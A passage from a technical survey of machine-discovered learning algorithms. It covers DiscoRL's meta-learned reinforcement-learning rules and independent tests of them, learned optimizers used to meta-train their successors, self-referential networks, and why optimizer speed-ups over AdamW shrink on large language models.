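Meta-training runs a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. The system estimates how well the agents perform after a number of updates and adjusts the meta-network's weights $\phi$ along the meta-gradient

$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \mathbb E\left[ (\nabla_\phi \theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J) \right]$$

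Here $J$ is the reward that the agents collect. The first factor measures how a change in the rule would change an agent's weights, and computing it requires backpropagation through a series of the agent's updates. The second measures how a change in those weights would change the agent's reward. New agents replace old ones after 20 million to 200 million steps, so the rule has to help agents both early and late in training.

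### Scores on Atari and beyond

Google DeepMind first discovered a rule on the 57 Atari games and called it Disco57. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, an online summary of the *Nature* article, reports that Disco57 achieved an interquartile mean score of 13.86 on those games. Researchers compute this mean by placing each score on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player, discarding the lowest and highest quarters, and averaging the rest. On typical games, agents trained with Disco57 beat random play by almost 14 times as much as the human did.

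According to the same summary, this was higher than any published result of a hand-designed rule, including MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learns a model of the game and plans with it. Disco57 also took less time to run than MuZero.

The rule then trained new agents on benchmarks that were not used to discover it. It beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, it would have come third in a 2021 competition, even though it used none of the hand-made subgoals or extra rewards that designers often add.

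For Disco103, the team added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a collection of three-dimensional tasks, to the discovery environments. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on all the other benchmarks in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. More varied environments probably contributed to this gain, but Disco103 also had more agents and nearly twice the compute:

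| | LPG | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery environments | 15 toy tasks | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 |
| Agents at a time | 960 | 128 | 206 |
| Hardware | 16 TPUv2 cores | 1,024 TPUv3 cores | 2,048 TPUv3 cores |
| Duration | about 24 hours | 64 hours | 60 hours |
| Core-hours | about 384 | 65,536 | 122,880 |

A TPUv3 chip has two cores, so Disco103 took about 61,000 chip-hours, roughly a fiftieth of what VeLO's meta-training used. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, as much experience as three ordinary Atari experiments. The compute figures cover only the final discovery runs, not the years of development before them.

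### What the discovered predictions contain

LPG had largely rediscovered the value function. DiscoRL's free predictions, $y$ and $z$, contain something else, perhaps because its designers supplied a value estimate separately. Oh and colleagues (2025) report that the predictions identify important events, such as large rewards, a moderate time ahead. The predictions also contain information about the policy's future entropy, meaning how undecided the agent will be among its actions.

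DiscoRL's predictions depend on different parts of the screen from those that matter most for the policy and the value estimate. Changing the predictions for later states strongly affects the targets for earlier ones, so DiscoRL has developed its own form of bootstrapping. Nobody has yet turned these observations into a formula that could replace the network, whereas AutoML-Zero and the search that found Lion produced programs that researchers could read and simplify.

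### What people still designed

People chose the agent's architecture, the five outputs, the distance measure in the loss, the optimizer and the whole meta-training procedure. They also gave DiscoRL a value function, which LPG lacked. DiscoRL is therefore less of a discovery from scratch than LPG, though its results are far better. The discovered part is still large, because the meta-network determines what the agent should do more often and what the free predictions should mean, and hand-designed algorithms differ most in these two choices.

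The Atari score of 13.86 comes from the same games on which the system discovered the rule. People also developed many of the rival algorithms on Atari, which makes the comparison less unfair, but the results on other benchmarks are still more informative. All these comparisons use published scores, and agents in different papers often differ in network size, tuning and amount of experience. Unless these match, a higher score can't be credited to the learning rule alone.

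### Tests by independent users

Google DeepMind released the weights of Disco103 and code for training agents and repeating the discovery, according to its *DiscoRL* page. This allowed others to test the rule under their own conditions.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, DeepMind's hand-designed algorithm from 2015, on six tasks. The agents had small networks with 64 units per layer and learned for 4 million steps. On the four Atari games, they received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. The table shows the average score of five agents; higher is better. It includes Gaspard's own discovered rule, also called GREMLIN, and the untrained network that rule started from.

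| Task | DQN | Disco103 | GREMLIN | Untrained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 | −499 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 | −185 |
| Breakout | 9.18 | 1.55 | 3.48 | 1.42 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 | 150 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 | 161 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 | 75 |

DQN was ahead on four tasks and Disco103 on two. Disco103 did hardly better than an untrained rule on Breakout, even though Breakout was one of the environments used to discover it. The test conditions were far from the large image-based agents and long runs for which Google DeepMind developed the rule, and Gaspard reports no tuning of either method for the six tasks. The scoring also slightly favoured DQN, because its agents always took the action they rated highest while the others sampled actions from their policies. The test shows that a user with a small network and a small budget can't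 expect Disco103 to beat an old algorithm, but it doesn't refute the Atari result.

Gaspard also repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale, training a rule called GREMLIN on 16 random neural networks instead of games made by people. Each network served as a game with its own rules and rewards. After 225 million steps and about 616 GPU-hours, GREMLIN trained better agents than its untrained version on all 26 games in the study, ten of which were not used in meta-training. DQN still did better on most of the games. Disco57 had learned from about 150 times as many steps, so GREMLIN's weaker results may reflect its smaller budget, the artificial games or both. Gaspard made only one discovery run, but it is useful evidence that the procedure works outside Google.

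*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined what the recurrent memory in Disco103 does. Luo used small games such as Catch, in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball, and multiplied all the rewards by constants between 0.001 and 1,000. Disco103 learned well over this whole range, but when Luo reset its memory after every update, it learned well only with constants of 1 or more. The memory therefore helps the rule adapt to the size of the rewards, which users of other algorithms often have to adjust by hand.

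Luo also found a case where the baseline's settings determined which agent did better. Agents learned Catch, and then the effect of their actions suddenly reversed. Disco103 recovered better than DQN, leading by 0.516 in area under the learning curve. But both agents learn partly from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and its size affects how long outdated experience remains in use. The buffer accounted for Disco103's apparent skill at adapting, since Disco103 trailed DQN by 0.090 with buffers of equal size and by 0.315 when Luo emptied the buffer at the reversal.

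In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 with agents that learn to cooperate, a task that was not part of its discovery, and compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for such problems. They also varied the learning rate and the reward for exploration in 432 runs to check that the results did not depend on one setting.

In the kitchen game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.49 with their usual partners but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, partly because they collided less often. In a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 was slightly ahead after a million. The two methods still differed in network width and in how they stored experience, so the learning rule may not explain all of these gaps.

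None of these users tested the central claim by training large agents on Atari with equal networks and tuning for Disco103 and the best competing algorithms. Their experiments show that the released rule works for other people and on unfamiliar problems, but it did not consistently outperform hand-designed algorithms.

### Training language models

Companies use reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason and write code, so a better learning rule could matter a great deal there. *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule* announced one programmer's PyTorch version of Disco103, intended for experiments on language models. The accompanying page, *disco-103*, reports a 99% success rate on Catch but no language-model results, and nobody appears to have published any by late 2026.

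The number of actions is a practical obstacle to training language models with Disco103, which uses 601 numbers to represent the value of each action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, but a language model chooses each word or part of a word from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. If each entry counts as an action, the value estimates alone would need about 60 million outputs at every position in the text. Someone would have to redesign this part of the agent, and the existing rule might not work well with the new design.

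*Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) learns only one part of the training algorithm. It uses evolution strategies to look for a better way to limit how much a language model changes in each update. The rest follows GRPO, a hand-designed algorithm common in this field.

### Choosing a method of discovery

DiscoRL used meta-gradients to train a neural network, but researchers can also find rules by evolution or ask a language model to write them. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on several kinds of learned rule, including LPG and the learned optimizer OPEN. It also tested distillation, which means training a new network or fitting a formula to imitate an existing rule. The table summarizes the paper's advice.

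| Method | Experience needed | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a neural network directly | Much | Rules with many inputs or a long memory | Slow, and people can't read the result |
| Distilling it into a network of the same size | None extra | Rules that already work and have a short memory or none | Can't rescue a poor rule |
| Distilling it into a formula | None extra | Rules with very few inputs | Seldom transfers better |
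| Asking a language model for code | Little | Few, easily understood inputs and a good algorithm to start from | Needs tuning on each new task |

The language model's proposals for a rule that limits policy changes in PPO, a standard algorithm, did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones. They stayed close to PPO, which already works on many tasks. The language model failed on a version of OPEN with 12 inputs, many of them unusual. Its best proposal for a recurrent version was almost the same as Adam.

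No known algorithm uses predictions without a preset meaning, so Goldie and colleagues had no starting point to give the language model and did not ask it to improve LPG. The same difficulty applies to DiscoRL, so training its network directly was sensible.

The comparison is limited because the researchers meta-trained each rule only once, and the proposed programs had the advantage of learning rates tuned for each task. The language model was o3-mini, which is now old, and newer models might cope better with many inputs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a more recent search with a language model, reports a median gain of 39.8% over its own version of the hand-designed algorithm SAC on 17 tasks.

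### Why the approach succeeded in reinforcement learning

No experiment has compared discovery in reinforcement learning with discovery in other fields under equal conditions, so explanations of DiscoRL's success are hypotheses, some with partial support.

Hand-designed rules may leave more room for improvement in reinforcement learning. Goldie and colleagues point out that the field often borrows algorithms from other kinds of machine learning even though they fit it poorly. Greater freedom in designing the learning rule probably helped too, because LPG lost its advantage when its developers fixed in advance what the agent should predict.

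Games also supply unlimited experience with little effort, and designers can easily add new games. Both LPG and DiscoRL improved with more environments, although DiscoRL's compute grew too. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) chose LPG's training environments automatically, favouring those where LPG performed worse than a reference algorithm.

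Perhaps most important, DiscoRL was trained on the kind of task it was meant for. Its agents played full Atari games for up to 200 million steps, while VeLO and Celo2 were trained mainly on networks far smaller than those people wanted to train. LPG's results fit this explanation, since it was trained on toy environments and performed worse than A2C on Atari. But DiscoRL also had a richer design than LPG and well over a hundred times the compute, and nobody has run its full procedure on toy environments to separate these causes. GREMLIN comes closest, but its budget was too small to settle the question.

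## Learned optimizers that train learned optimizers

In the projects described so far, people designed the search. Adam trained VeLO's weights, for example, and a hand-written evolutionary loop produced Lion. In a few experiments, researchers have instead used a learned optimizer to meta-train the next one.

### Sooner or better

A learned optimizer used to meta-train its successor could produce the same successor sooner or produce a better one. Suppose Adam needs 30 days to meta-train an optimizer, and that optimizer needs only 15 days to meta-train a second one. If the second is no better than the first, it will also need 15 days to meta-train a third, so the saving over Adam doesn't grow from round to round.

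The meta-loss has a lowest possible value,

$$\mathcal L^* = \min_\phi \mathcal L(\phi)$$

which depends on the inner tasks, the length of the inner runs and the architecture of the learned optimizer. It does not depend on the method that searches for $\phi$, so no outer optimizer can get below it. Meta-training usually stops well above $\mathcal L^*$, because it gets stuck or the budget runs out, and a faster outer optimizer may then produce a somewhat better result from the same compute. To go below $\mathcal L^*$, someone has to change the architecture, the tasks or the meta-loss. A lower meta-loss also doesn't guarantee better results on new tasks.

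### The comparison with a compiler

In 2020, Metz and colleagues used their finished learned optimizer to train new ones from random starting weights. Its own meta-training had included nothing like this task. They compared it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.00003, which they had used to train the original, and at 0.001, which worked better in short runs. For the first 10,000 outer steps, the learned optimizer did about as well as Adam. After that, its results worsened and training eventually diverged.

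The limit of 10,000 steps was also the length of the inner runs in the optimizer's own meta-training. The researchers concluded that the optimizer would have to be meta-trained on longer inner runs to be useful for longer meta-training. It also made no progress until they added a hand-designed step, clipping every entry of the meta-gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1, as they had done for Adam.

Metz and colleagues compared the experiment to the first time a compiler compiles itself. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. The first compiler for a new language has to be produced by other means, such as writing it in an older language. Once it can handle enough of the new language, programmers can rewrite it in that language and have it compile its own code. Such a compiler is called self-hosting, and Metz and colleagues cite a 1962 example from MIT.

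Having a compiler compile itself is a good test of whether it is complete, but doesn't improve its translations. If the compiler generates fast code, the self-compiled version will run faster but translate other programs the same way as before. Compiling it once more will normally change nothing. Of the two gains, self-compilation provides only speed, because the successor is produced sooner but is no better. The 2020 optimizer showed neither gain over Adam, though matching Adam on such an unfamiliar task was a surprisingly good result.

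### Ten optimizers that trained one another

In 2021, Metz and colleagues removed Adam from the process altogether. They started with ten learned optimizers whose weights were random and had them train one another, using a form of population-based training:

1. Assign each optimizer a trainer, chosen at random from the ten.
2. Let the trainers adjust the optimizers' weights for about three hours.
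3. Pick two optimizers at random, run both on 100 inner tasks and keep the weights of the better one, along with its trainer.
4. With a probability of 50%, switch to a different trainer from the population. With a probability of 10%, draw a new unroll length of 200, 300, 400 or 800 steps.
5. Return to the second step.

The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 CPU cores, or about 13,700 core-years, compared with roughly 5,000 for the 2020 optimizer. At first the optimizers diverged or learned slowly because the optimizers training them were just as random. Much of the early progress probably came from selection among the ten optimizers. After several days, the best performed about as well as Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. Meta-training then sped up, and the final optimizers outperformed Adam even when the researchers tuned its learning rate separately for each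 task.

Metz and colleagues attribute the acceleration to positive feedback, in which the optimizers become better trainers as they improve. This is plausible, but training with a fixed optimizer can also start slowly and then speed up. Using Adam to train the same ten optimizers under the same selection rules could have separated the two explanations. The paper reports no such control, so we can't tell from it how much of the acceleration came from self-training.

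Beating tuned Adam doesn't show that self-training produces better optimizers either. The 2020 optimizer was trained with Adam, and it also beat Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task. On tasks from its meta-training, its average normalized loss was 0.077, compared with 0.150 for Adam. The 2021 comparison likewise used only the kinds of task on which the ten optimizers had trained.

People chose the architecture, tasks and selection rules, which stayed fixed for all ten days, so the process could approach $\mathcal L^*$ but not lower it. The researchers also did not take the final optimizer, start again with ten random ones and measure whether the second round was faster or ended at a lower loss. That would have tested recursion more directly than one long run in which trainers and trainees improved together.

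### VeLO and a copy of itself

By 2022 the team wanted to use learned optimizers to speed up its own research. In an appendix to the VeLO paper, Metz and colleagues write that the optimizers from 2020 and 2021 were not reliable enough to do all the meta-training. VeLO was a better candidate, partly because its training tasks had included small learned optimizers. The table shows the results of using VeLO to train other learned optimizers.

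| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Three small optimizers, each for one image task, with meta-gradients from ES | Matched or beat tuned Adam on two, diverged on the third |
| Five similar cases, with meta-gradients from backpropagation | Matched or beat tuned Adam on all five, but less stably |
| A small optimizer for a mixture of four image datasets | Matched tuned Adam |
| An optimizer of VeLO's own design for the same mixture | Diverged with small batches of tasks; stayed behind tuned Adam with batches four times as large |
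| An optimizer of VeLO's own design, at full scale | Diverged after about 500 steps |
| An optimizer of the 2020 design, at full scale | Kept improving during a run of three days |

"Tuned" again means that only Adam's learning rate was adjusted. On the first group of tasks, NAdamW did at least as well as VeLO after a search over 1,000 combinations of NAdamW's settings.

The full-scale runs used about 4,000 machines and based each update on 20,480 inner tasks. The meta-loss for the copy of VeLO fell at first and then rose sharply. The researchers suspected that VeLO's design, in which one network sets the weights of many smaller ones, was too unlike anything in its training. They tried the 2020 design to test this explanation, and its success is consistent with it. But they lacked the resources to repeat the runs or vary the conditions, so a less fundamental problem could also have caused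 the failure.

Neither full-scale run produced a successor as good as VeLO. At best, both new optimizers matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks, whereas VeLO had beaten tuned Adam on all 83 tasks of its main benchmark. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and VeLO had trained for four weeks instead of a few days. Metz and colleagues concluded that "the goal of self-improving optimizers is currently out of reach".

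Their explanation points to a difficulty for any attempt to train learned optimizers with learned optimizers. To become good at meta-training, an optimizer should be trained on it. At VeLO's scale, a single inner task would then be a procedure that takes weeks on thousands of chips. Small versions are feasible, but VeLO's results show that success on those doesn't carry over to the full version.

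### A faster trainer with a worse product

Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, directly measured the difference between faster and better. Their learned optimizer works without gradients. It draws a population of candidate solutions around a central point, scores them, and uses a network with fewer than 500 parameters to set how much each candidate influences the next central point. They meta-trained it on simple mathematical functions of two to ten variables.

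Because this optimizer can improve any list of numbers that has a score, it can also work on its own parameters. The self-training version started from random parameters and repeated these steps:

1. Draw many variations of the optimizer's parameters and score each variation on the inner tasks.
2. Let the current optimizer use the scores to choose where to draw next.
3. If a variation beats the best score so far, make it the new current optimizer, and search widely again around it.

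At the start this is little more than random search that keeps the best result. As the current optimizer improves, its choices in the second step should improve too.

Lange and colleagues compared this version with two others. One searched with CMA-ES, a strong hand-designed method, and the other with a learned optimizer from an earlier round, which stayed frozen throughout. The frozen optimizer raised the score on the training functions fastest, but the optimizers it produced did poorly on simulated robot-control tasks outside meta-training. Those produced by CMA-ES and by self-training did well on these tasks.

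A faster search therefore led to a worse successor, at least on new problems, which the training score alone would not have shown. The researchers speculate that self-training guards against overfitting because each optimizer must both perform well on the inner tasks and keep improving itself. They averaged five runs, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run, but they did not test the explanation. Self-training worked, but it showed no clear advantage over CMA-ES, a method designed by people.

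*Evolution Transformer* (2024) tried another form of self-training with a much larger network of about 300,000 parameters. In each round, 64 randomly altered copies of the network attempted the same mathematical problems, and the original learned to imitate the most successful attempts. The resulting network could train small networks to classify digits and to balance a pole on a cart. On a task with a swinging pendulum, performance rose and then fell again with both sizes of random change the researchers tested. The paper describes the method as needing no separate meta-optimizer, but the imitation step still used ordinary gradient descent.

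### Networks that rewrite their own weights

In all these experiments, a learned optimizer's weights stay fixed while it trains another network. A self-referential network can instead change all its own weights, including those that determine the changes. Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) proposed this design and showed that it is possible in principle. His companion paper from the same year describes special inputs and outputs through which the network observes its errors and reads and changes its weights. Each weight has an address, like a location in a computer's memory. Synced's *Toward Self-Improving Neural Networks* (2022) quotes him calling the work a "thought experiment".

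A practical version came almost three decades later from Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. At each step, the weight matrix $W$ turns the input into an ordinary output and three further results: two vectors, $k$ and $q$, and a step size $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out some rescaling, the matrix then changes as follows:

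$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta_t \left( W_{t-1} q_t - W_{t-1} k_t \right) k_t^\top$$

If $k$ has length 1, the update moves the matrix's response to $k$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its response to $q$. The new matrix produces the next $k$, $q$ and $\eta$, so each update also affects later updates.

Irie and colleagues tested the self-referential network on classifying images after seeing a few labelled examples of each class. With five examples per class from Mini-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, it reached 61.4% accuracy. A similar network, in which fixed weights control the changes to a second set, reached 62.7%. When the images switched midway from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-referential network scored 53.3% on the photographs and the other network 50.4%. Being able to change the way it adapts may have helped. However, gradient descent had set its starting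 weights, so its ability to self-modify still came from a hand-designed algorithm.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without a separate meta-optimization algorithm. They started from random weights and let the network modify itself as it ran. They stored the resulting versions and ran the better ones more often. People designed this selection rule, but the network generated the changes itself.

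The first task was to choose between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that gave nothing. After about 40 modifications, the network always chose the rewarding lever, but hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best version, was just as effective. When the levers swapped places at random times, the network learned to switch, as long as it received the reward as an input. On the pole-balancing task, it improved faster than hill climbing and kept the pole up for about 100 steps, while common versions of the task last 200 or 500.

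Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the pole-balancing result as a sign that selection favoured better ways of self-modifying as well as better behaviour. But the network's changes to itself might have been more useful than random noise from the beginning, without improving over time. Giving early and late versions of the network the same task and number of modifications would help settle this. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their evaluation minimal and leave open whether selecting the better versions is itself a simple meta-optimizer.

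### Language-model agents as optimizers

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) replaced the small network with a language-model agent that monitors a run and can rewrite the optimizer's code at 20 points during training. A second agent, the meta-agent, studies the results of earlier runs and improves the first agent's instructions, written advice and library of tested code. Claude Opus 5.5 served as both agents over five generations of improvements on three training tasks.

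The scores on those three tasks rose, from 10.48 to 14.33 with Opus 5.5. A score of 10 means the result was ten standard deviations better than with the task's original optimizer and schedule. These standard deviations are small because the original results varied very little from run to run. For the small language model among the tasks, an improvement of ten standard deviations would lower the loss only from 4.48 to 4.40.

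On six tasks that the meta-agent had not used, the improved instructions raised GPT-5.5's average score from −0.36 to 3.11 and also helped GPT-6.1. They helped Opus 5.5 on four of the six tasks but lowered its average score. On the held-out machine-learning tasks, transfer peaked early and then declined as later generations specialized in the three training tasks. As in the experiment by Lange and colleagues, optimizers that scored better in training did not reliably perform better on other tasks.

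Lu and colleagues describe the system as recursive because each generation builds on the advice and code of earlier ones. The meta-agent's instructions and the underlying language models never change, so the optimizer agent gets better while the method of improving it stays the same. The researchers note that they did not compare inheritance with the same number of independent attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying many versions and keeping the best.

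## Why the advantage shrinks on large models

A faster optimizer saves the most compute on large models, but machine-discovered optimizers have done worst there. The table compares the main cases. Its compute figures leave out earlier development and can be compared only by order of magnitude, because the chips differ.

| System | What the machine searched for | Cost of search | Largest test | Best rival | Outcome |
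|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Whole learning programs | 1.2 million CPU core-hours per experiment | Two-class image tasks | Two-layer network | Ahead by up to 3 percentage points |
| VeLO | Weights of a learned optimizer | 2.9 million TPU-hours | Language model, 8 billion weights | Adafactor | Ahead on small networks, unstable on this one |
| Lion | Code of an optimizer | 72,000 TPU-hours | 11 billion weights (7.5 billion for a language model trained from scratch) | AdamW, Adafactor | Ahead on images, level in perplexity on the language model |
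| Celo2 | Weights of a small network inside a partly hand-designed optimizer | 4.5 GPU-hours | Language model, 1.3 billion weights | Muon | Ahead of AdamW at 1.3 billion, slightly behind Muon at 124 million |
| Celo2 with ELO | The same | 6.4 GPU-hours | Language model, 1.3 billion weights | Muon | Ahead at 30 and 124 million, behind at 1.3 billion |
| DiscoRL (Disco57) | Training targets for game-playing agents | 33,000 TPU-hours | 57 Atari games | MuZero | Highest published score |

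A single explanation is unlikely to fit every case. VeLO failed on models with more than about 500 million weights, whereas Celo2 remained stable but was compared with a stronger baseline. DiscoRL, the exception to the shrinking advantage, learned its rule on full-scale versions of the games its designers cared about.

### From proxy tasks to large runs

A proxy task usually has a smaller network than the real task, as well as fewer training steps, smaller batches and less data. Any of these differences can change which optimizer performs best.

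The clearest evidence comes from hand-designed optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten others on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Muon was the best optimizer when models were trained on the "Chinchilla" amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight, which a 2022 study had found to make the best use of a fixed compute budget. With eight times as much text, SOAP and Kron overtook Muon, and with sixteen times as much, even NAdamW beat it on the smallest model. Anyone who searched using only short runs would have picked Muon and missed the optimizers that work better on long ones.

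Wen and colleagues also saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. A search that saves time by dropping optimizers that start slowly can therefore discard the one that would have finished with the lowest loss.

An optimizer can also appear to lose its advantage on a larger model when it only needs different settings. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tuned several optimizers on a language model with 190 million weights and then trained models with up to 1.4 billion. When they kept the same learning rate and weight decay, the speed-ups of Muon, SOAP and Shampoo over AdamW soon vanished. The speed-ups stayed at about 1.4× when they adjusted the learning rate using μP and made the weight decay inversely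 proportional to width.

Thérien and colleagues added μP to learned optimizers for this reason, and Celo2 again lets the user set the learning rate, which VeLO does not.

But proxy tasks can't be the whole explanation. Celo2 learned from 8×8-pixel images and still beat AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Muon has no meta-trained weights, but it also lost most of its advantage on larger models in experiments by Wen and colleagues.

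### Untuned baselines

Many papers on new optimizers took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues tested this recipe on a model with 100 million weights and found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. They list the claimed speed-ups over AdamW for ten new optimizers, nine of which were at least twofold. In their own tests, with every optimizer tuned, none was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. SOAP's developers had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claim of 1.4 was the closest to the measured result.

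Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer thoroughly. They started from settings close to those its inventors recommended, varied one setting at a time, and kept a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They stopped when no single change did so. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

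They then converted losses into speed-ups. For each model size they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss after $D$ tokens:

$$\hat L(D) = a D^{-b} + c$$

The curve gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. The speed-up is then the same kind of ratio as for VeLO, but measured in tokens instead of steps.

Speed-ups calculated in this way are very sensitive to tuning, because a language model's loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues use the approximation $L \propto C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the compute. For small changes this gives

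$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{0.05}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

so a loss 2% lower is worth about 40% more compute. If a poor learning rate raises AdamW's loss by 2%, a rival that is no better will seem to have a speed-up of about 1.4. By the same rough arithmetic, the gap of 0.011 between standard Celo2 and Muon on GPT-2 is worth about 7% of the compute.

Weak baselines explain some of the early promise of machine-found optimizers. VeLO's advantage in translation, for example, disappeared when its developers tried 100 combinations of settings for Adam instead of 20. Weak baselines can also make an advantage seem to shrink with size, because engineers have often spent longer refining the recipes for large models. But Wen and colleagues tuned with similar care at all sizes and still found smaller speed-ups on larger models.

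Their benchmark also tested Lion independently. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but it fell further behind as the models grew.

### Muon and SOAP at larger scale

AdamW and Lion treat each weight separately. Muon, SOAP and Kron are matrix-based, which means that they also use the arrangement of the weights in rows and columns. SOAP builds on Shampoo, a method from 2018. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$, it keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, which record how the gradients of different rows and columns vary together. The eigenvectors of these averages, $Q_L$ and $Q_R$, define new coordinates in which the rows and columns are almost uncorrelated. SOAP expresses the momentum $M$ in these coordinates, divides by the typical gradient size as Adam does, and converts the result back:

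$$\Delta W = -\alpha\, Q_L\, \mathrm{Adam}\!\left(Q_L^\top M Q_R\right) Q_R^\top$$

If $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ leave the coordinates unchanged, this is simply Adam.

Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion weights, about 1.3 times at up to 0.5 billion and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, after 193 billion tokens, the model trained with Muon had a lower loss than the one trained with AdamW but a slightly lower average score on ten language tasks (66.98 against 67.15). Extending the trend, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with the amount of text recommended by the Chinchilla scaling rule, but they did not train a model of that size.

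Qiu and colleagues used the same architecture and similar sizes but found a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times. Weight decay may explain part of the disagreement. AdamW's decay usually weakens automatically when users lower the learning rate for a wider model. Muon's best learning rate hardly changes with width, so its decay stays just as strong unless someone reduces it. Wen and colleagues kept one weight decay for Muon at every size because they had found no need to change it in sweeps up to 0.5 billion weights. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, Muon lost much of its advantage when they did not reduce its decay for wider models.

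*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), as Qiu and colleagues report, found a larger steady speed-up of 2 between 0.4 and 1.5 billion weights. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) puts Muon's saving between these figures. It fits curves of the form $L = A C^{-\alpha}$ to runs with AdamW and Muon and finds nearly the same exponent, about 0.05, for both. The ratio of the compute they need for a given loss is then

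$$\frac{C_{\text{AdamW}}}{C_{\text{Muon}}} = \left(\frac{A_{\text{AdamW}}}{A_{\text{Muon}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

which doesn't depend on the loss, so the advantage neither shrinks nor grows over the range tested. At the loss chosen for the comparison, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute.

The largest comparison is NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which trained two mixture-of-experts models. Such models pass each token through only a few of many specialized blocks. One had 30 billion weights, with 3 billion active for any token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion, with 8 billion active, and trained on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both. On the larger model, the average score on coding tests was 63.5 with Muon and 59.0 with AdamW, but on mathematics it was 80.8 with Muon and 84.0 with AdamW.

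SOAP needed changes before it worked at this scale. To save time, the standard version updates its coordinates only every ten steps and leaves out the newest gradient. With large batches, the outdated coordinates made the loss jump, and training diverged on a model with 8 billion weights. Khona and colleagues updated the coordinates at every step with the current gradient and improved the estimates of how the gradients vary together. SOAP then did slightly better than Muon on a model with 30 billion weights.

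These results contradict a simple reading of Wen and colleagues' prediction, but the conditions differed. Khona and colleagues used batches of at least 25 million tokens for most of each run, and AdamW performs poorly with large batches. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) measured this effect with a fixed amount of text. When the batch grew from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens, AdamW's loss rose from 3.370 to 3.956. The loss of FOAM, a lower-memory variant of SOAP, rose only from 3.309 to 3.364.

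Wen and colleagues gave AdamW its best batch size, so their speed-up of 1.1 times is a fair estimate for someone with a modest number of chips. A company that spreads a run over thousands of chips needs large batches and may gain more from Muon or SOAP. The exact gain is uncertain because Khona and colleagues give no overall speed-up and did not tune each optimizer separately, instead transferring learning rates between optimizers by matching the typical size of the updates.

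A better optimizer can therefore still help on models with tens of billions of weights, but it is hard for machine search to find one that also beats Muon and SOAP.

### Memory and time per step

A common way to train with AdamW takes up to 16 bytes of memory per weight, according to Ranganath. The weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient 2, a more precise copy of the weight 4, and AdamW's two averages 4 each. Lion and Muon store only one average, so they need 12 bytes. VeLO and Celo2 store four, so they need 24 bytes at the same precision. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is about 1.7 terabytes, compared with 1.1 for AdamW.

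Celo2's memory use is a disadvantage but not a decisive one. NVIDIA used SOAP to train a model with 30 billion weights, even though SOAP stores more than Celo2, about six numbers per weight for a square weight matrix.

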